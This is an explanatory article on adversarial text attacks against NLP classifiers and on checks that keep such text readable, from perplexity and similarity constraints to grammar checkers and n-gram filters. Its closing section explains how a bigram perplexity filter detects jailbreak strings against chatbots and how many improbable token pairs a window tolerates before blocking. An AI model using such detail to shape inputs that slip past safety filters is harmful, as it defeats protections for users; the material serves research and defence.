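# Keeping adversarial text readable: language-model filters, similarity constraints, lexicon checks and human feedback

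## How adversarial text is generated and why it is often unreadable

An adversarial example is an input altered or written so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while the input still meets stated constraints. Researchers use programs to search for such inputs, to measure how easily a model fails and to collect its failures as training data. The model under attack is the victim model, and the program that produces the inputs is the generator.

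*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of the same name, gives an example from sentiment classification, the task of labelling a review positive or negative. A classifier labelled the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When a generator replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the review negative with 100% confidence. The two reviews mean the same thing, so the mistake is the classifier's.

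*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same generator turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". An error on that sentence is much weaker evidence against a classifier, because nobody writes that way and it is hard to tell what the right label is. Researchers have tried to make generated text more readable by scoring it with a language model, requiring similarity to the original, penalising words outside a lexicon and training on human judgements. Where each method fits depends on how the generator works.

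### The four parts of a text attack

The *TextAttack* paper breaks an attack into four parts:

- A goal function decides whether the victim's output counts as a failure. For a classifier the goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- Transformations are the edits the generator may make, such as swapping a word for a synonym or deleting a letter.
- Constraints decide which edited texts are acceptable, for instance only those in which the new word is the same part of speech as the old one.
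- A search method picks which edits to try, and in what order.

Let F be the victim model, x the original text and x′ an edited version. The goal function G(F, x′) is true or false, and so is each constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′). *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space S(x) as all texts that the transformations can reach from x and that satisfy every constraint. The attack succeeds if the search finds an x′ in S(x) for which G is true. G depends only on the victim's output, so only the constraints or a careful choice of transformations can keep the text readable.

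The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 movie reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before any attack, which left 157 to attack. The generator succeeded on 128 of those, a rate of 81.5%.

### A greedy word-substitution search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers treated as a vector, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A sentence encoder produces one embedding for a whole sentence. A threshold is the minimum similarity score a candidate needs to pass.

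The generator behind both examples above is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and the victim in much of this work). TextFooler needs only the victim's labels and confidence scores. On "Perfect performance by the actor" the published algorithm would run as follows, with invented confidence figures:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the victim's confidence in the correct label falls. If it is 0.99 for the full review and 0.60 without "perfect", that word scores 0.39. If a deletion flips the label by itself, the word's score also includes the gain in confidence for the new label.
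2. Sort the words by score and drop function words such as "by" and "the".
3. For the top word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
4. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if the sentence encoder's similarity score falls below a threshold.
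6. Query the victim with what is left. If any candidates flip the label, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the victim's confidence most and go on to the next word.

The search is greedy because it never revises a choice. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several partly edited versions at once. Greedy search takes little compute and works well. Jin and colleagues cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on movie reviews averaging 20 words from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about one word in six and querying the classifier 166 times per review. The ranking in the first step matters a great deal, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when they picked words at random instead.

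### Why the output degrades

Adversarial text is often unreadable partly because text is discrete. An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, so that a person still sees a pig while the classifier outputs "airliner". By contrast, every edit to text is visible, so a generator can at best make edits that readers accept. It can change a token's embedding slightly, but the new embedding usually matches no token, and the nearest token may be a word that makes no sense in the sentence. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) identifies this conversion from numbers back to words as the problematic step.

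The search also tends to pick rare words, because the goal function counts only the victim's error and victims tend to handle rare words badly. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the victim's training data. For TextFooler on a set of news items, the median was 736 occurrences for the original words and 18 for the replacements. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 4,240 to 19.

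One of the four generators they tested, BERT-Attack, mostly avoided this pattern, with medians of 585 and 344 on the news items. It takes its candidates from a masked language model, which fills in a blanked-out word from context, and its similarity constraint is very loose. BAE, a close relative with a much stricter sentence-similarity threshold, produced replacements with a median of 4 occurrences. Hauser and colleagues suspect that a generator with more freedom finds effective swaps among common words, while a tightly constrained one has to use words that are rare in the training data. If they are right, tightening a constraint on meaning can make the vocabulary odder.

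The constraints also let some bad substitutions through. TextAttack's reimplementation of TextFooler lets nouns and verbs replace each other despite the part-of-speech check. According to comments in its code, the released TextFooler program uses a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, while the paper gives 0.7. The reimplementation also skips the sentence-similarity check for texts shorter than fifteen words, which would exempt both reviews quoted at the start. Jin and colleagues list some of their own method's failures, including "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where "motorcycle" replaced "biking".

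TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so small changes can add up and a text can pass every check yet end up far from the original. A good part of TextFooler's reported success rate came from this drift. When Hauser and colleagues made the program compare each version with the original, at the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on the news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

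How bad adversarial text looks depends on what judges are asked. Jin and colleagues asked people to rate grammar from 1 to 5, and adversarial texts seemed nearly as grammatical as the originals, scoring 4.01 against 4.22. Hauser and colleagues showed raters the changed word and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps, shown in context, scored above "somewhat agree". Since one bad swap spoils a text, each additional swap makes it less likely that the text keeps its meaning. At 24% per swap, the chance that three swaps all preserve meaning is about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that 96 to 99% of the successful examples from the four generators fail to preserve meaning. The calculation wrongly treats swaps as independent, and it concerns meaning more than readability, but the gap between the two studies is far too large for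 these limitations to explain.

Attack success rates are hard to compare because looser constraints raise the rate and lower the quality of the text. Jin and colleagues reported a higher rate for TextFooler than an earlier generator that used a genetic algorithm had achieved, but this lead came from TextFooler's looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, at 95.0% to 91.1%, but used about forty times as many queries.

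### Types of attack and their typical faults

Word substitution, the method TextFooler uses, produces real words in the wrong form or the wrong sense. Newer generators still do this. *LBA* (2026), which describes an attack on models that return only a label, showcases its fluency with a text in which "buttocks" replaces "notch" and "expeditious" replaces "prompt".

Character edits change letters inside a word, such as turning "fantastic" into "f4ntastic". Readers can usually recognize the intended word easily, but the altered word is not in any dictionary. This makes character edits the easiest to catch, and a basic spellchecker can undo many of them.

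Optimised token strings are much harder to read. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a short string that would mislead a sentiment classifier when placed in front of any review. They used the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement token would increase its error. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The words are unrelated because the search didn't require neighbouring tokens to make sense together.

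A trained generator is a language model that learns to rewrite inputs and is rewarded when the victim model makes errors on them. Wong (2017) trained one against a spam filter in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, and it produced messages that drifted off topic, filled up with company jargon or collapsed into repetition.

All of these methods still work. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Models without special training failed in at least 93% of attempts, whether the edits were crude character and word changes, gradient-guided token swaps or swaps proposed by a masked language model. The generator was allowed up to 512 steps per text, which is generous. Against the models that score answers, the masked-model swaps, which are the most natural of the three, needed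 about 49 steps on average, while the gradient-guided swaps needed about 94. More natural edits therefore did not make the attack harder on those models, but a text may still be unreadable after 49 individually plausible swaps.

### Hard constraints and soft penalties

A readability check can enter a search in two ways. A hard constraint discards any candidate that fails it: with a quality score q and a threshold τ, the generator drops x′ whenever q(x′) < τ. A soft penalty discards nothing. It subtracts from the candidate's score in proportion to its fault, so that the search maximises

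victim's loss(x′) − λ · fault(x′),

where the loss measures how wrong the victim is and the weight λ sets the price of a fault.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, used both a hard constraint and a soft penalty to make trigger strings more sensible. The hard constraint allows only common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The soft penalty is 0.00005 times the string's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the tokens low probability. A perplexity of 10,000 therefore gives a penalty of 0.5, while the victim model's loss ranges from 0 to 5. With these changes, the search returned the English phrase "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the best strings of this kind cut accuracy on positive reviews from 0.91 to 0.04.

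The repair made the string readable but also doubtful as an adversarial example, because the classifier may not have been wrong. A person who read "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a glowing review might also call the whole text negative. Wallace and colleagues had banned sentiment words from their triggers for this reason, so the two results do not measure the same thing.

Under a hard constraint, a candidate that barely passes is as good as one that passes easily, so the search tends to settle near the threshold. Under a soft penalty, a large enough gain against the victim model can outweigh any fault in the text. This is why Wong's generator produced jargon even though its reward included a term for staying close to the original. The weights also trade one kind of quality against another. Among the settings that *LBA* compares, the one with the lowest perplexity (189) changed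 the most words (15.5%), and the one that changed the fewest (12.4%) had a perplexity of 207.

### Repairing a generator and protecting a receiver

The same readability check can be used inside a generator or in front of a deployed system. In a generator, it keeps test examples valid, so that a failure on them is evidence of a weakness in the victim model. A check that is too lax counts nonsense as evidence of weakness, while one that is too strict hides real failures. In front of a deployed system, the check rejects unreadable input before the model processes it. If it is too strict there, it also blocks text from ordinary people who misspell, use slang or write in a second language.

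Only the generator has both the original and the edited text, so only it can test how similar they are. A receiver can still measure the perplexity of the text that arrives or look up its words in a lexicon.

The two jobs conflict, because a generator that already contains the receiver's check will send only text that passes it. Arockiaraj and colleagues point out that simple heuristics easily detect a string like "zoning tapping fiennes", and they built their sensible triggers partly to show that attacks can be made harder to detect.

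## Grammatical, fluent, meaningful and unsuspicious text: four different requirements

"Readable" covers several properties of a text, and most checks test only one or two of them. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Grammaticality: the text follows the rules of the language, such as agreement between subject and verb.
- Fluency: the text is expected, which in practice means that a language model gives it high probability.
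- Preservation of meaning: the edited text means what the original meant.
- Non-suspicion: a person reading the text would not guess that somebody, or some program, had altered it.

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on adversarial text slightly differently, into semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. They illustrate each by breaking it in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning, which breaks semantics. "Shall I compares thee" breaks grammaticality, though the meaning is still clear. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" breaks overlap, which is character-by-character similarity to the original. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks non-suspicion, because "gonna" first appeared in print two centuries after Shakespeare and a reader may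 suspect tampering.

That list differs from the one above in including overlap instead of fluency. Overlap is easy to compute, usually as Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. But it is a poor guide to readability. One edit turns "people" into the non-word "peopleg", while turning "Great" into the English word "Gargantuan" takes six. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* gives another example, changing "movie" to "mov1e", which takes one edit but which any reader notices at once.

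### Six test sentences

The six texts below fail in different ways, and no single check sorts them all correctly.

| Text | Grammatical | Expected | Meaning kept | Unsuspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A grates, lanky flick" | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| "among those peopleg" | Yes, apart from the invented word | No | Yes | Perhaps, as a typo |
| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | No | No | No | No |
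| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Gargantuan character interaction" | Yes | No | Roughly | No |
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | Yes | No | There is no original | Depends on the reader |

TextFooler generated three of the examples in the table while attacking a BERT classifier of film reviews, and Morris and colleagues chose them as typical failures. Their example of broken grammar is "A grates, lanky flick", which was originally "A grating, emaciated flick". For lost meaning, they cite a review in which the "ride" in "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "motorbike". Their example of suspicious text is "Gargantuan character interaction", which replaced "Great character interaction". The other entries in the table are based on reasoning, not measurement.

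The string that starts with "consulting hourahead" came from Wong's trained generator. The spam filter it attacked ignored word order, so an unordered list of words typical of legitimate office email was enough to get a high score. "Among those peopleg" contains a single stray letter and represents invented words in general. The last sentence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky published in 1957, is not an attack, so a filter that blocks it makes a false rejection.

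Every entry in the "Expected" column is "No", so a probability test should catch all five faulty texts. It would also catch Chomsky's sentence, which is a reason not to rely on probability alone.

### Why probability is a poor test of grammar

Chomsky wrote the sentence to argue that grammar is something other than probability. Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", had ever occurred in English, so he claimed that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. That claim is false. As *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) points out, most language models give the grammatical order a higher probability. Chomsky had assumed a model that counts whole sentences, in which every unseen sentence scores zero, and practical language models don't work that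 way. His broader point survives, because a sentence can still be perfectly grammatical and very improbable. (It is no longer a clean test case. Linguists quote it so often that a language model trained on web text has probably seen it many times.)

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of how the two are related. In their framework a writer starts with a message m and either words it correctly (G = 1) or makes an error (G = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

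P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all messages m and over g = 0 and 1.

They assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, that errors have a small probability ε, and that a writer can make K different errors at each step. The correct wording of a message m then has a probability of about (1 − ε) · P(m), and a version with one error has a probability of about ε · (1 − ε) / K · P(m). The ratio of the first to the second is K/ε, which does not depend on the message. If ε were 0.01 and K were 100, the correct version would be 10,000 times as probable as the faulty one.

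If two strings carry the same message and differ by one error, comparing their probabilities is a good test of grammar. The comparison fails for unrelated strings, because a faulty sentence with a common message can be more probable than a correct sentence with a rare one. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested the framework on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found, as it predicts, that probability separates unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical strings poorly. Within pairs, probability is a good signal but only a statistical one. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), every model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical counterparts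 on average.

A probability check works better for a generator of adversarial text than for a receiver. The generator can compare the edited text with the original, which mostly cancels out the effect of the text's meaning on its probability. A receiver has no original and needs a fixed threshold. Some linguists argue that language models have not learned grammar because no probability threshold separates good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that their framework predicts poor separation even for a model that has learned the grammar. Either way, a filter with a fixed threshold will block some correct sentences about unusual things and pass some faulty sentences about ordinary ones.

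Text with worse grammar can receive a higher probability from a language model. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared several generators on tasks such as detecting fake reviews and abusive posts. Their own generator damaged grammar more than the others did, yet its output scored as more fluent under a language model. They suspect that language models are trained on so much informal text, such as tweets, that they no longer assign sloppy writing a low probability.

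Linguists also use a third notion, acceptability, which is whether speakers find a sentence all right. It often matches grammaticality, but *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) notes exceptions in both directions. Many people find Chomsky's sentence unacceptable even though it is grammatical, and people accept ungrammatical sentences in poems and casual speech. Researchers disagree about whether acceptability is yes-or-no or a matter of degree. If it is a matter of degree, a soft penalty suits it better than a hard constraint.

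### Meaning, labels and suspicion

Most generators require the meaning to stay the same so that the correct label does too. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the label, but Morris and colleagues describe an exception. If a classifier has to decide whether a passage is in modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

The label can also survive a change of meaning, and this is much more common. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues attacked a classifier of IMDb film reviews. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest movies i ve ever seen", but readers still rated the full review as very negative because the rest of it was scathing. Overall, 93% of TextFooler's successful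 examples kept their original sentiment. Hauser and colleagues found that only about a quarter of TextFooler's swaps preserve meaning, but they used different texts and measured meaning rather than sentiment. A long review can stay negative even when several of its words change meaning.

People who write such examples by hand do worse on this measure. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 people to fool the classifier by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. The participants succeeded on about half of the reviews, and only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment.

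Suspicion depends on the reader and the setting as well as the text. A sentence that looks normal in a child's homework would look odd in an academic paper. Morris and colleagues propose to measure suspicion by asking judges to identify the altered texts in a shuffled mix of real and altered ones. A text passes if the share of judges who call it computer-altered is below a chosen limit.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, distinguish non-suspicion from imperceptibility, the usual aim in attacks on images. A change is imperceptible if a viewer can't see it even with both versions side by side, whereas an unsuspicious text only has to avoid raising suspicion in a reader who has never seen the original. In one of their examples, the original review begins "graced with the kind of social texture". One generator dropped a letter and produced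 "gaced", which a reader might take for a typo. TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which uses only dictionary words but looks far stranger. For the same reason, "among those peopleg" may well attract less suspicion than "Gargantuan character interaction". Genuine text can also seem suspicious. In the judgements that Morris and colleagues collected, five out of ten judges thought a computer had altered a review that was in fact unchanged.

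### What a grammar checker finds

Of the four requirements, grammar has the most mature software. LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, applies thousands of hand-written rules for English, statistics on rare word sequences, and a language model for words that people often confuse. Morris and colleagues ran it on the original and adversarial versions of the same texts. It found more errors in the adversarial version for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of those from GeneticAttack, an earlier generator that searches with a genetic algorithm.

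TextFooler's rate was 61% on Yelp reviews and 28% on single-sentence film reviews. Longer texts give a generator more chances to make errors, but part of the difference may come from the checker, which has trouble parsing the film sentences because they are all in lower case with punctuation separated from the words.

Many of the errors were of kinds that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples from the two generators, seven error types turned up more than ten times as often in the adversarial texts as in the originals. Four of them accounted for most of the cases:

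| Error | Example | Count in originals | Count in adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflected verb where the base form belongs | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| Missing form of "be" | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |

These are mostly errors of inflection, as expected when a program swaps words without adjusting their endings. The second row's failure in the grammar column is a measured result, because that row includes the first test sentence. The checker suggested "a grate", "a gratis" and "grates", none of which restores "a grating", so a checker can detect a bad swap without being able to undo it.

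The counts need a baseline, because any word substitution can introduce an error. Mozes and colleagues supplied one by running LanguageTool on the reviews that people had altered by hand, leaving out errors of capitalisation:

| Who altered the review | Average errors per review | Share with more errors than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.8 | – |
| SememePSO | 11.0 | 22.4% |
| GeneticAttack | 11.1 | 37.1% |
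| People | 11.2 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 11.7 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 15.0 | 92.4% |

GeneticAttack did about as well as people who were trying to keep the grammar intact, so its 32% in the earlier study is not as bad as it looks. SememePSO, which picks replacements from a database of basic units of meaning, did better than people. TextFooler did clearly worse than people, although it added less than one error per review on average. BAE was by far the worst. In the review about the dullest movie, it wrote "one of the liest movies". "Liest" looks like the end of a longer word, which would make it the same kind of error as "peopleg".

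Adding a grammar checker to a generator guards against some errors with little loss of attack success. When Morris and colleagues later tightened TextFooler's constraints, the grammar check reduced the attack success rate less than either of the two similarity thresholds did. However, a grammar checker misses many problems. In principle, one with a spelling list should flag "peopleg" and several words in the "consulting hourahead" string, but not the motorbike, the gargantuan interaction or Chomsky's sentence.

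A grammar checker is close to useless as a filter in front of a deployed system. Unmodified IMDb reviews average 10.8 flagged errors each, so a rule that blocked any text with an error would block nearly everyone. A limit on the number of errors would not help much either, because reviews altered by TextFooler average only 0.9 more errors than the originals, whose error counts have a standard deviation of 5.7.

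### Whether attacks have to be readable at all

Researchers often take it for granted that a real attacker needs readable text. Tonni and colleagues quote a version of the argument from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), who studied how people perceive adversarial text. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. People read the texts that many language systems process.
2. The attacker wants to affect those people, for instance by getting them to click a link or believe a fake review.
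3. A text that people find garbled or machine-made has little effect on them.
4. So an unreadable attack achieves next to nothing, even if it fools the model.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, adds that both people and grammar software can easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, which makes such text a poor way to attack a real system. The claim about software is weak, because such software also finds many errors in ordinary reviews.

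The first premise fails wherever nobody looks at the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. The thief can hold anything in front of the camera. Similarly, malware has to run, but it doesn't matter what it looks like.

The third premise doesn't apply in other cases, because the reader doesn't mind the alterations. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, and the viewers accept odd cropping because they want to see the fight. Morris and colleagues describe the same kind of collusion around illegally shared PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't care as long as they can follow it.

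Chen and colleagues challenge the third premise most strongly. They argue that somebody who posts abuse on a website wants it to get past the filter and be understood, and that it doesn't matter whether readers notice the strange spelling. They therefore treat fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries as an attacker's main goals, and text quality as secondary.

Chen and colleagues had human judges rate how well each attack on fake reviews preserved the original message, with 2 as the maximum. A generator that edits characters scored 2.00 despite leaving visible misspellings, while BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words with other real words, scored 0.45. Chen and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack scored low because its replacement words were very uncommon. But counts by Hauser and colleagues show that it mostly chose fairly common words, so its very loose similarity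 constraint seems a likelier cause.

What an attacker needs therefore depends on the situation. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five, which translate to text roughly as follows:

- The attacker must change a given item so subtly that nobody can tell the versions apart. No edit to a text can meet this standard.
- The attacker may change a given item freely as long as its content survives, like the boxing pirate. Only meaning matters.
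- The attacker may send anything that looks genuine to a person. Only non-suspicion matters, and there need not be an original.
- The attacker may send anything that carries a certain payload, such as a spammer's advertisement. The payload has to be intelligible, and the rest can be anything.
- The attacker may send anything at all, like the phone thief.

They looked for a real product or service in which attackers would be bound by the first of these and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps attackers because it may keep an attack unnoticed for longer, but those who can't manage it have other options.

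The argument for readability still holds in some important cases. A phishing email has to pass a spam filter and then convince a stranger, and standard security advice tells people to watch for bad writing. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when fluent. Grammar and fluency matter to these attackers mainly because they help the text avoid suspicion.

Researchers also use adversarial examples to train models, and they hold nearly opposite views on how much the quality of those examples matters. The 2019 survey accepts invalid words and broken syntax only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. Chen and colleagues think quality matters for training and matters least for security. The disagreement shrinks if faults that preserve the meaning are separated from faults that change it. "Mov1e" still means "movie", so a review containing it keeps its correct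 label and can reasonably be used for training. But "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" teaches the classifier a mistake if it keeps the positive label of the original review.

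## Scoring text with an n-gram language model

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram language model, the simplest kind of language model, estimates a token's probability by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 tokens in a large training text. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one previous token, and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two. When n = 1, the model uses no context, so the score depends only on word frequency, as in word-frequency defences. Neural networks have replaced n-gram models for most purposes, but an n-gram score takes only a few table lookups to compute, and a person can check every step by hand.

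### From counts to perplexity

The probability of a text is a product with one factor per word, each conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₘ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) · … · P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁).

Counting can't supply the later factors. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, point out, people invent new sentences all the time, so even the whole web contains too few copies of any long opening. An n-gram model therefore drops all but the last n − 1 words of the context. For a bigram model each factor becomes

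P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) = C(wᵢ₋₁ wᵢ) / C(wᵢ₋₁),

where C is the number of times a word or pair occurs in the training text.

The first test sentence can be shortened to "a grates flick", and its original to "a grating flick". Suppose the training text has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and contains "a" 1,000 times, "grating" 20 times and "grates" 10 times. "A grating" occurs 4 times and "grating flick" once, while "a grates" and "grates flick" never occur. The two word pairs in the original then get probabilities of 4/1,000 and 1/20, and both pairs in the altered phrase get zero.

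Zeros are a problem because a single one makes the probability of the whole text zero, and plenty of good English is missing from any training text. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a text that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens not to contain "ruby slippers". The simplest remedy is add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every possible pair. Since each word now has V extra pairs, where V is the size of the vocabulary, the denominator grows by V:

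P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) = (C(wᵢ₋₁ wᵢ) + 1) / (C(wᵢ₋₁) + V).

Long texts have smaller probabilities than short ones simply because they have more factors. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities. If the model predicts k words, then

perplexity = (1/P₁ · 1/P₂ · … · 1/Pₖ)^(1/k).

A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicts the text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words at each step. In the example the model predicts two words, so k = 2:

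| | "a grating flick" | "a grates flick" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second word after "a" | 5/11,000 | 1/11,000 |
| Probability of "flick" after the second word | 2/10,020 | 1/10,010 |
| Both together | 1 in 11,022,000 | 1 in 110,110,000 |
| Perplexity | about 3,320 | about 10,500 |

The faulty phrase has about three times the perplexity of the correct one. A model that treated all 10,000 words as equally likely would give a perplexity of 10,000, so the n-gram model predicts "a grates flick" slightly worse than random guessing would.

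Smoothing also raises the perplexity of the sound phrase, which would be 71 without it. Add-one smoothing adds 10,000 imaginary continuations of "a" to the 1,000 real ones, so the imaginary ones dominate the estimate. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of real restaurant queries, it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. They consider it too crude for modern n-gram models. Adding 0.01 instead of 1 would give the sound phrase a perplexity of about 180 and the other phrase about 34,800, a ratio of 193 instead of 3. Interpolation, another alternative, averages the bigram estimate with the word's overall frequency, so an unseen pair of common words gets a higher probability than an unseen pair of rare words.

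### Ranking substitutions and blocking input

A generator can use the score to choose between substitutions. Changing one word changes only two factors in the bigram product, the probability of the new word given the previous word and the probability of the next word given the new one. The other factors cancel when the generator compares the edited text with the original. In the example, the substitution makes the text 10 times less probable, however long the rest of the review is. The generator can limit this drop in probability with a hard constraint or use its logarithm as a soft penalty.

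A receiver has to rely on a fixed threshold. Any threshold between 3,320 and 10,500 would work on the two phrases above, but a single substitution affects the perplexity of a longer text less. A substitution that makes a text 10 times less probable raises its perplexity by a factor of 10^(1/k), where k is the number of predicted words. That factor is 3.2 for two words but only 1.02 for a hundred. Filters therefore often compute perplexity over short windows and block the text if any window scores too high. In a window with seven predicted words, the same substitution raises the perplexity by a factor of 1.4.

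### An early bound on the change in probability

Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, built the comparison with the original into a word-substitution generator. It accepts an edited text x′ only if

| log P(x′) − log P(x) | < γ,

where x is the original. They set γ to 2 for restaurant reviews and for fake-news detection. With natural logarithms, this allows the edited text to be at most e², or about 7.4, times less probable than the original. "A grates flick" would narrowly fail under the bigram counts above, since it is 10 times less probable and log 10 is 2.3.

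Kuleshov and colleagues computed the probabilities with a trigram model. They trained a separate one on each task's training data so that it would reflect what a restaurant review or a news article normally looks like. The TextAttack library's version of this attack uses GPT-2 instead, so results from the library are not evidence about the trigram bound.

The bound limits increases in probability as well as decreases. Kuleshov and colleagues wanted a clumsy original to stay about equally clumsy, so the generator also rejects an edit that makes the text much more probable, such as one that corrects a glaring error. Because the bound applies to the whole text, replacing a rare word with a common one can offset an ungrammatical swap elsewhere.

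It is doubtful whether the bound made the text more readable. Kuleshov and colleagues asked people to rate the writing quality of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. Ratings went from 2.37 to 2.38 for restaurant reviews and from 2.72 to 2.47 for news articles. For spam, ratings went from 2.64 to 2.75 with the bound switched off, because the messages were often too malformed for the language model to be useful. Altered texts therefore kept their quality at least as well without the bound as with it, although the tasks differ too much for this to be a proper test. The ratings are also a crude measure, since even the original restaurant reviews scored only 2.37.

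Some plainly ungrammatical swaps remained in the news articles, such as "petition responsibility" for "claim responsibility" and "never until has" for "never before has". One likely reason is the small training set of about 5,300 articles, which would lack most of the three-word sequences in a new article. When both the original and altered sequences are missing, the swap barely changes the score.

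### A filter built from a trillion tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, had far more data. Their victim models are chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, and their adversarial examples are jailbreaks, inputs that get the chatbots to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks contain long strings of unrelated tokens, which a readability check should catch.

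They counted token pairs in about a trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of text, and applied add-one smoothing. The sample includes web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and program code. This variety is useful because a perplexity filter can wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns. The filter slides an eight-token window along the input and computes the perplexity of the seven predictions in each window. It blocks the input if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276.

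To set that threshold, Boreiko and colleagues scored ten million windows of ordinary text that they had kept out of the counts, and chose the value that 99.9% of them pass. They then tested several scores and window lengths on 95 machine-optimised strings from earlier attacks. With windows of eight or sixteen tokens, bigram perplexity flagged all 95.

The threshold is very lenient. A model that treated all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely would give every text a perplexity of 32,000, and the filter blocks only passages that the bigram model predicts worse than that. It can still catch random strings because token pairs missing from the training data raise perplexity sharply. The average token occurs about 31 million times in a trillion tokens, so the model gives a token that never follows it a probability of about 1 in 31 million.

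A single missing pair is far from enough to trigger the filter, though. Suppose the other six predictions in the window each have an inverse probability of 170, the bigram perplexity that Jurafsky and Martin report for newspaper text. The window's perplexity is then about 960. Three missing pairs raise it to about 31,000, which still passes, and four raise it to about 173,000, which triggers the filter. The filter therefore detects passages in which most of the neighbouring tokens don't belong together, but not isolated mistakes.

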